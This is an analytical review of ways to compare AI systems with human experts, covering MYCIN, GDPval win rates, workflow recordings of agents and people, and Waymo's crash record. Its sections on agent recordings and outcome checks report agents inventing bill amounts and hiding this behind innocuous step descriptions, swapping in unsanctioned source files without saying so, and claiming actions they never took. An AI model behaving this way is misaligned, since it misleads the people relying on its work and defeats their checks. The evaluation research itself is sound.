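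MYCIN came first, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to say that its advice was about as acceptable as the specialists'. The developers later worked out how the evaluators would have scored if they had judged each other. The evaluators averaged about 70%, and four of the eight beat MYCIN. They may have had an unfair advantage, since they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

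The developers also checked whether the evaluators contradicted themselves. In 15 ratings, an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to his own, and in 22 he gave different ratings to identical treatments from different prescribers. Together, these made up 4.6% of the 800 ratings. Some evaluators may have been reacting to the doses, which the form also showed, although they were instructed to judge only the choice of drug.

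Ratings were a poor guide to safety. The highest-rated specialist missed a treatable cause in one case, while the lowest-rated missed none. The doctors who had treated the patients also missed none, but partly because they prescribed more drugs than necessary. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

Ten cases are also very few. Even in a random sample, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, and these cases were deliberately difficult. Yu and colleagues mention further tests on several hundred cases, but say they could not ask the evaluators to rate more than 100 prescriptions.

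### Asking one panel to solve and judge

Avelino Gonzalez, who proposed putting a drifting model back on the expert's path, later worked on a blind method with two German computer scientists. *A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel, 2002) uses one panel of experts, where Yu and colleagues used two. The experts and the program solve the same cases. The researchers then remove the names and shuffle the solutions, and each expert rates every solution, including his own, as correct or incorrect. He also says whether he is sure, and he can decline to rate a solution if he feels unqualified.

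This arrangement provides information about the judges as well as the program. Knauf and colleagues estimate each expert's competence on each case from five signs:

- whether he felt able to solve the case and rate the solutions
- how often he was sure when he rated other people's solutions
- whether he rated his own solution as correct
- whether he was sure about that rating
- how the other experts rated his solution.

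The program's score on a case is then a weighted average:

score = Σ (competence × certainty × rating) / Σ (competence × certainty)

The rating is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and certainty is 1 for "sure" and 0 for "unsure". Suppose an expert with a competence of 0.9 is sure that the program is right, two others with competences of 0.8 and 0.3 are sure that it is wrong, and a fourth is unsure and so has no effect on the score. The score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.45. Without the competence weights, it would be 1/3.

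Some of the five signs are questionable. An expert will often recognise his own solution, so a high mark for it may only show that he has a good memory or is stubborn. If he sees a better solution and marks his own as wrong, his competence rating falls under this method, even though he has learned something. As with Dawid and Skene's method, an expert who is right when the others are wrong also gets less weight.

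The scores can help developers repair the program. If a rule leads to a conclusion that scored lower than an expert's alternative, Knauf and colleagues call the rule "guilty" and look for a replacement. They tried part of their framework on a program with 71 rules for identifying birds. That trial tested their way of generating test cases but not the blind rating, so the case for their weights rests on argument.

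### GDPval

GDPval applies blind judging to a much wider range of work. OpenAI started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, it selected the occupations with the highest total earnings in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work the professional produced in response. At least three experts reviewed each task. OpenAI published the requests and files for a "gold subset" of 220 tasks, five per occupation, which would take a professional nearly seven hours each on average. The results below come from this subset.

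To grade a model, an expert from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then compares the model's work with the professional's without knowing which is which. The expert picks the better one or calls a tie. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model would take one person about a year of full-time work.

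Two experts who graded the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time, counting half credit when only one of them called a tie. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which matters most for weak models. GPT-4o, for example, won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each rejected 87.5% of its work at random would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models, and explain that these models' work is easier to tell from a professional's. Chance probably contributed too. They consider kappa, which corrects for chance, less suitable because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa can handle ordered scores.

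OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which compares the two pieces of work using a rubric written by experts. It agrees with human graders 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agree with each other. If chance agreement is about 50%, its agreement above chance is only three quarters of theirs. The grader agreed with people less often about work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because they required internet access. OpenAI recommends human graders where possible.

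At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The first version of the paper described this as "just over half" of the tasks, which Patwardhan and colleagues corrected to "just under half" in the 2026 conference version.

Appearance accounted for some of the differences between models. Claude was strongest on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and led on plain text. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting it to check its files before submitting them removed the squares, and the changes raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients care about such defects, but fixing them doesn't improve the advice in the document.

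OpenAI has since announced much higher scores. In December 2025 it reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons, and in March 2026 it reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Stronger models have come out since.

Unlike GDPval, GDPval-AA compares models only with each other. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gives models the public GDPval tasks, has a language model compare their work, and turns the results into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 150 points above another should win about 70% of comparisons with it. The ratings don't measure how either model compares with a professional.

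### What a win rate means

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the agent's work to one particular professional's. It doesn't measure whether either piece of work was good enough to use.

An agent exactly as good as the professionals would score 50%, not 100%, if ties counted as half. OpenAI's headline figures count ties as full successes, so the score for equal quality is higher. If a share t of comparisons are ties, it is

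(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

With 10% ties, an equally good agent would match or beat the professional 55% of the time, rather than 50%. The 47.6% at launch was therefore 7.4 percentage points below equality.

Graders' mistakes pull the score towards 50%. If two graders are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, as in the earlier calculation, 71% agreement implies that each picks the better piece about 82% of the time. An agent whose work was better on every task would then win only about 82% of comparisons, and an agent that won 70% would be better on about 81% of tasks. GPT-5.4's 83.0% is slightly above the 82% maximum, so the calculation is too simple. It ignores ties, and graders are probably more reliable when one piece is much better than the other.

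The scores also provide little information about any one occupation. Each occupation has five tasks, so one task makes up a fifth of its result. A high overall score is poor evidence that a model can do the work of a nurse or a lawyer.

### Two agents that both win 70% of the time

Suppose two agents each beat the professional on 70% of tasks, but agent A makes a harmful error on 0.1% of all tasks and agent B does so on 3%. The win rate doesn't reflect this difference, because a loss counts the same whether the agent left out a helpful chart or recommended a dangerous dose. An agent can even win a task despite making a harmful error if the grader doesn't notice it.

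| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in 1,000 tasks | 700 | 700 |
| Harmful errors in 1,000 tasks | 1 | 30 |
| Chance that a random 220 tasks contain no harmful error | 80% | 0.1% |
| Average cost of a harmful error at which the savings disappear | About $360,000 | About $12,000 |

The last row uses Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate that a professional's work on a task costs $361 on average, and treats the agent's cost as negligible. It assumes that nobody checks the agent's work, that the rest of its work is usable, and that professionals make no harmful errors. A company could reasonably use agent A for work in which a serious mistake costs $50,000, but it would lose a lot of money using agent B.

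A test on 220 tasks would almost certainly reveal that agent B makes harmful errors, if someone looked for them and recognised them. It could not show that agent A was as safe as claimed, because that would take about 3,000 tasks without a harmful error, more than twice as many as the full set contains.

To find out how bad GPT-5's losses were, OpenAI asked other experts to rate the work that had lost to the professional's. About 3% of the losses were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about 26% were bad and unfit for use. Roughly half were acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. For the remaining 23%, the new experts thought GPT-5's work was better.

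The 3% is a share of losses. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons, and the catastrophic losses came to no more than about 1.8% of all its work. That is much closer to agent B than to agent A, but the category includes both insulting a customer and giving a wrong diagnosis, which can do very different amounts of harm. OpenAI did not have experts rate the severity of errors in GPT-5's wins or in the professionals' work. The figure therefore leaves out any catastrophic errors in the wins, and we can't tell whether 1.8% is worse than the professionals' own rate.

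Having a person check the work reduces the danger, but also most of the savings. If an expert reviews the agent's work and redoes the task whenever it isn't good enough, the expected cost is

agent's cost + review cost + (1 − win rate) × professional's cost

A review costs $86 on average. With GPT-5, the total is about $1 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307 per task, 15% less than the $361 it costs to have a professional do the task from the start. Without review or corrections, GPT-5 would be 474 times cheaper than the professional. An agent that won 70% of the time would cost about $195 per task with review.

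Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The formula assumes that the reviewer rejects everything he should. If he missed 30% of harmful errors, he would let through nine from agent B in every 1,000 tasks, and fewer than one from agent A. He may well miss more than the graders did, because they could compare the agent's work with a professional's and he sees only the agent's.

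Researchers could fix the main problem with little extra effort by also asking graders whether using each piece of work would cause harm. The graders would answer this for the professional's work too, still without knowing whose it was. Yu and colleagues did something similar when they counted missed pathogens separately from approval.

### Objections to GDPval

GDPval tells the model exactly what to do, while professionals often have to find out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues accept this objection and tested how much it matters by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers say they are working on more interactive tasks.

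GDPval also excludes tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, private personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. These limits make grading practical, but a high score is therefore weakest as evidence about the work that experts find hardest to describe.

Another objection is that the human standard for each task is one piece of work by one person. That person may have had a bad day, or may have had an advantage from writing the request and knowing what it meant. Patwardhan and colleagues address a related worry, that models will outgrow the test, by saying they could replace the human work with that of increasingly strong models. This would keep scores from reaching a ceiling, but the test would no longer compare models with people. It would be more useful to have a second professional do some of the tasks and to enter that work in the same blind comparison.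 The second professional's win rate against the first would show what a competent colleague scores, as the Stanford specialists' ratings did for MYCIN.

The graders also see only the finished files, and a ranking of trial sites can look sensible even when the agent worked from incomplete data. Patwardhan and colleagues claim only that the best models are approaching experts in the quality of their deliverables.

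## Recordings of people and AI agents doing the same tasks

A grader who sees only a finished spreadsheet can't tell where its numbers came from, but can often find out from a recording of the work. If people and agents have both been recorded doing the task, developers can also compare how they did it.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and AI agents doing the same 16 office tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation (administrative work such as matching invoices), writing and design. Fourteen of the tasks came from an existing benchmark that simulates a software company. For each task, the researchers hired three professionals through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and let them use whatever software they liked. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one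 running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. That makes 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings.

### From clicks to steps

The human recordings consist of screenshots, clicks and key presses, with an average of 5,831 actions each. Merging consecutive key presses and scrolls reduces this to 981, which is still far too many to compare one by one. The researchers' toolkit therefore turns each recording into a hierarchy of steps:

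1. A program compares each screenshot with the next and cuts the recording wherever the picture changes a lot, for example when the worker switches from a browser to a code editor.
2. A language model joins neighbouring pieces that belong together. Widening columns, putting a header in bold and adding borders become one step, formatting a spreadsheet.
3. The model describes the goal of each step in a few words, then groups the steps under broader goals until it reaches the whole task.

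The result resembles the tree in behaviour bounding, except that a model infers the goals from the screen instead of the expert stating them. This saves the expert a lot of work, but the model may infer the wrong goal.

Wang and colleagues checked the steps by having the same model judge whether each step's actions fitted its description. On average, the model approved 92.8% of the steps in human workflows and 95.6% in agent workflows, and its judgments agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.64. The check was lenient because they instructed the model to answer yes even if a step contained no actions. *Offloading Score* (2026), which reused the method with a newer model, reports a few empty steps with descriptions such as "No meaningful action visible".

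### How similar the workflows were

A language model then pairs up the steps that correspond in two workflows, and the researchers correct the pairs by hand. Their main measure is

match = matched steps in both workflows / all steps in both workflows

If a person takes six steps and an agent takes four, and five of the person's steps correspond to the agent's four, then nine of the ten steps match, or 90%.

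Wang and colleagues report that people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, almost always in the same order. That is the unweighted average of their figures for five types of work, which range from 72.1% for design to 90.0% for engineering. These figures probably cover only agents that reached the end of the task and people who worked without AI. For that group, their table gives 84.4%, compared with 74.6% for all pairs of a person and an agent. Two people shared 83.5% of their steps, so the agents that reached the end, whether or not their work was right, divided up the task much as a person would.

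The similarity largely disappears one level down, where agents matched people who wrote programs on 34.9% of steps and people who didn't on only 7.1%. Agents wrote code for almost everything, including slides and logos. The paper gives their rate of program use as 93.8% in one place and 100% in another. The lower figure, which would be 60 of the 64 runs, is more believable because a few agents got stuck looking for files before they could write any code.

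*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, found a similar pattern. It used a fixed list of 14 methods, such as "open" and "edit", whereas the model in Wang and colleagues' method can give the same step different names in different recordings. The study compared how 16 people and an agent did 30 computer tasks, and scored the similarity of recurring patterns out of 100. At the level of clicks and key presses, the similarity was 42.8 between the agent and the eight sighted people, and 86.2 among those people. At the level of methods, the figures were 73.5 and 76.8.

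The agent often left out things people did along the way, such as looking for help or closing windows they no longer needed. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also counted 45 different goals for the agent and 86 for the sighted people. This difference is less informative because the counts come from 30 runs by one agent and 240 runs by eight people, who would naturally show more variety.

Newer agents also solve tasks differently from people when they type commands instead of clicking. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built tasks from recordings that programmers had shared publicly, and tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. For each task that a model solved, they divided the number of different commands that the agent's and human's solutions shared by the total number of different commands in the two solutions. The median was 21.4%. If each solution used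 six different commands and they shared two, the result would be 2/10, or 20%. In one task, the agents' solutions had no commands in common with the human solution, but all were correct.

### Speed, cost and quality

Wang and colleagues' agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully, which makes the agents about eight and a half times as fast. The upper figure in the paper's introduction, "88.3–96.6% faster", is a reduction in the number of actions, which means little because an agent can write a whole file in one action.

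People charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude, or 96.2% and 90.4% less. These savings don't include the cost of having someone check the work. The researchers did not estimate costs for the other two agents.

Programs scored the work at several checkpoints, and the agents did much worse than the people:

| Average score (%) | People | OpenHands (GPT-4o) | OpenHands (Claude) | ChatGPT Agent | Manus |
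|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3 | 34.4 | 40.6 | 61.5 | 71.9 |
| Engineering | 91.7 | 22.9 | 41.7 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| Computation | 71.5 | 29.5 | 42.0 | 58.5 | 67.4 |
| Writing | 94.4 | 50.0 | 91.7 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| Design | 91.7 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| All tasks | 84.6 | 34.5 | 50.3 | 51.1 | 53.0 |

The agents were therefore 31.6 to 50.1 points behind. The paper's text gives the gap as 32.5–49.5%, and an appendix uses the same range for a different comparison, between the agents' scores and how far they got through the tasks. Part of the gap may come from the test environment, since ChatGPT Agent had trouble accessing the simulated company's websites. There were only two writing tasks and two design tasks, so different tasks could easily change the scores in those rows. All four agents are also old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

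Wang and colleagues describe invented data as a common problem but don't report how often it happened. They report wrong calculations in 37.5% of data-analysis cases, probably six of 16 runs.

### Five bills

One administrative task is to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet. Most people find this easy, but one agent couldn't read the images properly and made up the numbers.

| Person | Agent | Difference | Visible in the final file? |
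|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the bills and reads the amounts | Looks at the bills but fails to extract the amounts | Missing ability | No |
| Types into Excel | Writes a Python script to create the spreadsheet | Harmless for five bills, and a better method for thousands | No, but it doesn't matter |
| Enters the amounts on the bills | Enters five plausible amounts that it has made up | Concealed error | Only to someone who compares it with the bills |
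| Saves the spreadsheet | Saves the spreadsheet | None | – |

The benchmark could catch the error because it included the right answers. A manager who checked only that the spreadsheet had five rows, sensible amounts and a correct total would accept it.

Comparing the steps might not help either. Wang and colleagues found that when an agent made up data, the description of the step often repeated the instruction. In one example, the description was that the agent had created a script "to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed". This step would match the person's step of reading the bills, so the invented numbers would make the two workflows look more alike. To find the error, someone would have to open the script and compare the amounts with the bills.

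In another task, an agent had trouble reading the company reports it was given, so it used reports it found on the web instead. This may have done no harm, because the reports were public documents. If they had been a client's private accounts, the agent could have used the wrong company's figures, and the finished report might have looked just as good.

Newer studies suggest that outcome checks miss many failures. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Depending on the model and the setting, 27–78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes broke at least one of six requirements. These included following company policy, reporting data accurately, doing what the agent claimed to have done, and answering every question. A run could therefore be a "corrupt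 success" because the agent gave a forbidden refund or only because it left a question unanswered. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score broke a required procedure, although the model was the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Conversely, *OpenClawBench* (2026) points out that an agent that did nothing wrong may still fail because a tool is unavailable or the task is ambiguous.

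### Should an agent use the expert's method?

The best reason for an agent to copy an expert's method is that other people depend on it, as trainees depend on a TacAir-Soar wingman to fly like a pilot. An agent that copies bills into a spreadsheet isn't used to teach bookkeeping, and the business using it probably doesn't care whether it uses Excel or Python.

Teamwork between a person and an agent requires less similarity in how they work than training does. Manus failed some data-analysis tasks because it couldn't navigate the folders. In one trial, a person collected the files first, and the agent then produced a correct spreadsheet, finishing 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The two didn't need to use the same tools, as long as the person gave the agent the files it needed.

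Predictability is a weaker argument for imitation. Most people would expect a colleague who can't open a report to ask for another copy, and would be surprised if he used a different report without telling them. But an agent can be predictable without resembling an expert if it makes the same kinds of mistakes every time and its colleagues learn what they are.

Familiar methods can also make work easier to check. A manager who knows Excel can inspect the formula in a cell, but may not be able to follow a script. Wang and colleagues found that people who used AI to do a whole task took 17.7% longer than people who used none, partly because they had to review and debug the result. That figure seems to come from about three recordings, since only about a quarter of the 48 people used AI and a quarter of those used it for a whole task. These people may also have been less skilled already. Showing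 reviewers a summary of the agent's steps might help, but *From Review to Reuse* (2026) notes that little is known about what such summaries add for users.

Making an agent click through Excel would waste much of its speed, and code is less error-prone for processing 10,000 rows. Some human habits exist because of human limitations. For example, people in the study often reread their instructions, perhaps because they couldn't remember them all.

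An agent that copied people perfectly would also copy their mistakes. The professionals scored only 71.5% on the computation tasks, and Manus was already within about four points of that. Chu and colleagues had a language model remove typos and failed attempts from their recordings of people before using them as reference solutions.

The expert's method is also getting harder to identify, because a developer who records experts today may be recording another agent's method. People who handed a whole task to AI matched people working without AI on only 40.3% of steps, a lower share than most agents. The *Kolab* (2026) dataset consists entirely of recordings of professionals working with agents.

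Still, experts' methods contain knowledge that agents may lack. In 55.3% of the failed runs in *TerminalWorld*, the agent never tried a specialist tool that the human solution used. One agent spent 56 rounds trying to build a DjVu document by hand, although two programs that make them were already installed. Chu and colleagues don't give the corresponding figure for successful runs, so we can't tell how often not using the tool caused the failure. Wang and colleagues got an agent to do the bills task correctly by showing it how people had done it, but the same approach did not help Manus navigate the folders.

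Developers should therefore offer the expert's method as advice, and require it only where someone relies on it. For example, a wingman's turns and radio calls should match a pilot's, but in the bills task it is enough that every amount in the spreadsheet comes from a bill.

### When the agent is better than its judges

Agents may already be better than experts at some tasks. In GDPval, graders rated recent models' work as at least equal to a professional's in most comparisons. But results vary a lot between benchmarks. On one where the test is whether a client would pay for the work, the best agent in mid-2026 scored 4.17%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026).

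Agreement with experts becomes a misleading measure once an agent is better than they are. Suppose an expert is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and an agent in 98%, and they make their mistakes independently. They will disagree in

0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.6% of cases

The agent is right in 9.8% and the expert in 1.8%, so the agent is right in about five out of six disagreements. A developer who treated every disagreement as a bug in the agent would mostly be changing correct behaviour.

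An expert who can see the agent's work may do better than this, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Factoring 8,051 takes a while, but you can confirm in seconds that it equals 83 × 97. Many expert judgements can't be checked this quickly, and a good but unfamiliar choice can look like a mistake.

In GDPval (2025), graders agreed less about stronger models, and other experts sometimes preferred GPT-5 work that had lost in the original grading. This provides some indirect evidence that experts' verdicts may become less reliable as an agent's work approaches their own standard. It doesn't show what happens when the work is better than theirs, and Wang and colleagues' study can't show that either, because its agents performed worse than the people.

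Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in correct solutions. They would choose cases that experts often get wrong but whose answers are now certain, such as diagnoses that later tests confirmed. They would then show experts solutions to these cases, half correct and half with a planted error, and count how many errors the experts found and how many correct solutions they rejected.

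For some tasks, developers can test the result and ignore the method. The tests that Chu and colleagues used check only the final state of the computer, so an agent can pass with a better solution than the human's. Chu and colleagues accepted a set of tests only if the human solution passed all of them, doing nothing failed all of them, and incomplete versions of the solution failed at least one. But an agent that does better than the human gets no extra credit, and the tests can miss harm that nobody thought to look for.

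Rules about evidence and permission are another possible standard. Cao and colleagues, for example, require that all the data an agent reports appear in what it has read. A bookkeeper could check this for a financial analysis she could not have written herself, and the agent that made up the bills would fail. But an agent can report all its figures accurately and still draw a bad conclusion from them.

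## Deployed systems: what observation in use adds to testing

Developers who test an agent before release have to guess the conditions in which it will be used. Once the agent is in use, developers can count what goes wrong, including failures that nobody thought to test for. Automated driving provides the largest record of this kind. Millions of people also drive on the same streets, and the police record many of their crashes, so developers can compare automated systems with human drivers without asking experts to write a standard.

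### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. We can treat each mile as a test case, which the car passes if nobody dies. If its death rate is the same as the human one, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, this chance has to fall to 5%:

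n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the 3/n bound applied to miles instead of cases. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. A single death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

It takes much longer to show that the cars are better than people by some modest amount. If H is the human death rate and λ is the true rate of the cars, the distance is

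n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 comes from requiring 95% confidence, and the 0.842 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths, n is about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet around 500 years to drive. For a 5% improvement, n is 215 billion miles.

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that an automated system matches the human injury rate. Comparisons of automated and human driving therefore rely mostly on injuries.

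The human standard also changes. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock expected that better cars might reduce it further. But according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. Because people have started driving worse, an automated car needs fewer miles without a death to pass the test. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, about 224 million would be enough.

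A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put an automated car on the road without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to developers' existing confidence. The contributor adds that the calculation assumes unchanging conditions, which is normally wrong, but still finds it useful because a claim that even under ideal conditions would need more evidence than anyone has is certainly too optimistic.

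### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but it does not meet their condition of no deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but comparisons of this kind count crashes regardless of fault. Even if that were the only death, 271 million miles would show only that the rate was below about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles.

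Waymo compares more frequent outcomes. The table shows the number of crashes its cars had and the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard way to calculate limits on a rate from a count, and do not include uncertainty in the human figures.

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
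|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Someone reported injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious injuries in Atlanta, where its cars have driven only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of avoiding any.

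The improvement also varies a lot by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of human drivers'. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines which vehicle hit the other, using the crash reports that operators of automated cars must file with the American road safety agency. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit another vehicle about 12 times (95% interval 5 to 23) for every 100 times another vehicle hit it, whereas human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

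That means about 85 of the 169 human-driven cars in the table were hit from behind. If Jang's ratio also holds for Waymo's 88, about 79 of them were hit from behind and nine hit the vehicle in front. So Waymo's cars seldom run into the vehicle in front, but other drivers seem to run into them about as often as they run into human-driven cars. This is a rough estimate, because Jang's data cover several operators and end in 2024.

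An automated car might also get hit because it brakes when the driver behind doesn't expect it to. Jang finds no sign of this, since automated cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact less often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). But this doesn't rule out unexpected braking as a cause, because a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when another car hits it.

### Is the comparison fair?

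Waymo has to report every contact that causes damage, however slight, while human drivers often don't call the police. The road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes and at least 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The adjustment uses a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.

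Streets also differ in difficulty. The human figures cover passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence about driving on them.

A less obvious problem is that many of Waymo's cars have nobody inside to be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars that crashed had no passenger. Someone was injured in 28% of a set of 167 driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with a passenger, the 28% rose to 44%, so the empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Even this comparison is imperfect, because cars with passengers may travel at different times and on different routes from empty ones.

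Fewer people in cars means fewer injuries, which is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the software drives well. The airbag figures partly address this objection, because an airbag in the other vehicle can inflate whether or not anyone is in the Waymo. Crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

Waymo's cars are newer and better equipped than the average car, but this seems to explain very little of the difference in insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively.

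Jang reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison and found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would report to the police. Waymo's website lists the institute's research chief among its safety research partners, so the two have some connection, but the result is still better evidence than a company's assessment of itself.

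Outsiders depend on the operators for much of the data. Jang used a language model to read crash descriptions that the operators had written. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The model identified only seven of these from the descriptions, despite instructions to go by the points of contact. Its output seems to have followed the operators' framing, so Jang used the recorded points of contact for the rear-end analysis.

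Averages can also hide conditions in which automated cars do badly. In a 2024 study that Jang cites, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles by circumstances and found that the automated vehicles had about five times the odds of crashing at dawn or dusk. Their data included cars with driver-assistance systems, which still need a human driver, so the result may not apply to Waymo.

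The average also covers many versions of the software. Waymo's researchers found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, and the figure after 271 million is 82%. This consistency is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a new error in the next update.

### The average driver and the attentive one

Waymo's comparison uses the average crash rate, which includes drivers who are drunk, asleep or reading their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Leaving out the crashes that involved alcohol would lower the human death rate from 1.09 to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. A car would then need about 470 million miles without a death to match it. (This ignores the miles driven by drunk drivers, which should also be left out.)

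Most other agents in these studies are compared with someone good at the job, whereas Waymo's cars are compared with the average driver, a standard that includes impaired and inattentive people. That average is the right standard for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would save lives, but an attentive, sober driver is a better one for judging whether a particular crash was avoidable. If impairment and inattention caused half of all injury crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction compared with the average driver would be a 64% reduction compared with the attentive, sober one.

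Nobody has crash statistics for drivers who always pay attention, so Waymo built a model of one. The model, called NIEON, is unimpaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. It estimates when such a driver would respond:

1. The driver expects other people to behave normally, for example that a car waiting in a side street will stay there.
2. The car begins to move, and evidence builds up that the expectation was wrong.
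3. After a delay that depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear, the driver brakes or swerves.

Waymo's researchers fitted the delays to recordings of real drivers in crashes and near misses. The delay has to vary, because people respond much faster to a car that suddenly shoots out than to one that creeps forward.

In a 2022 study, researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They put the model, and then Waymo's software, in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

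The percentages seem to correspond to 10 and 12 crashes out of 16, a difference of only two crashes. Waymo also built both the software and the model it was compared with. Every case was a crash that a human driver had failed to avoid, and reconstructions of human crashes can't show what happens in situations that are easy for people but hard for the software.

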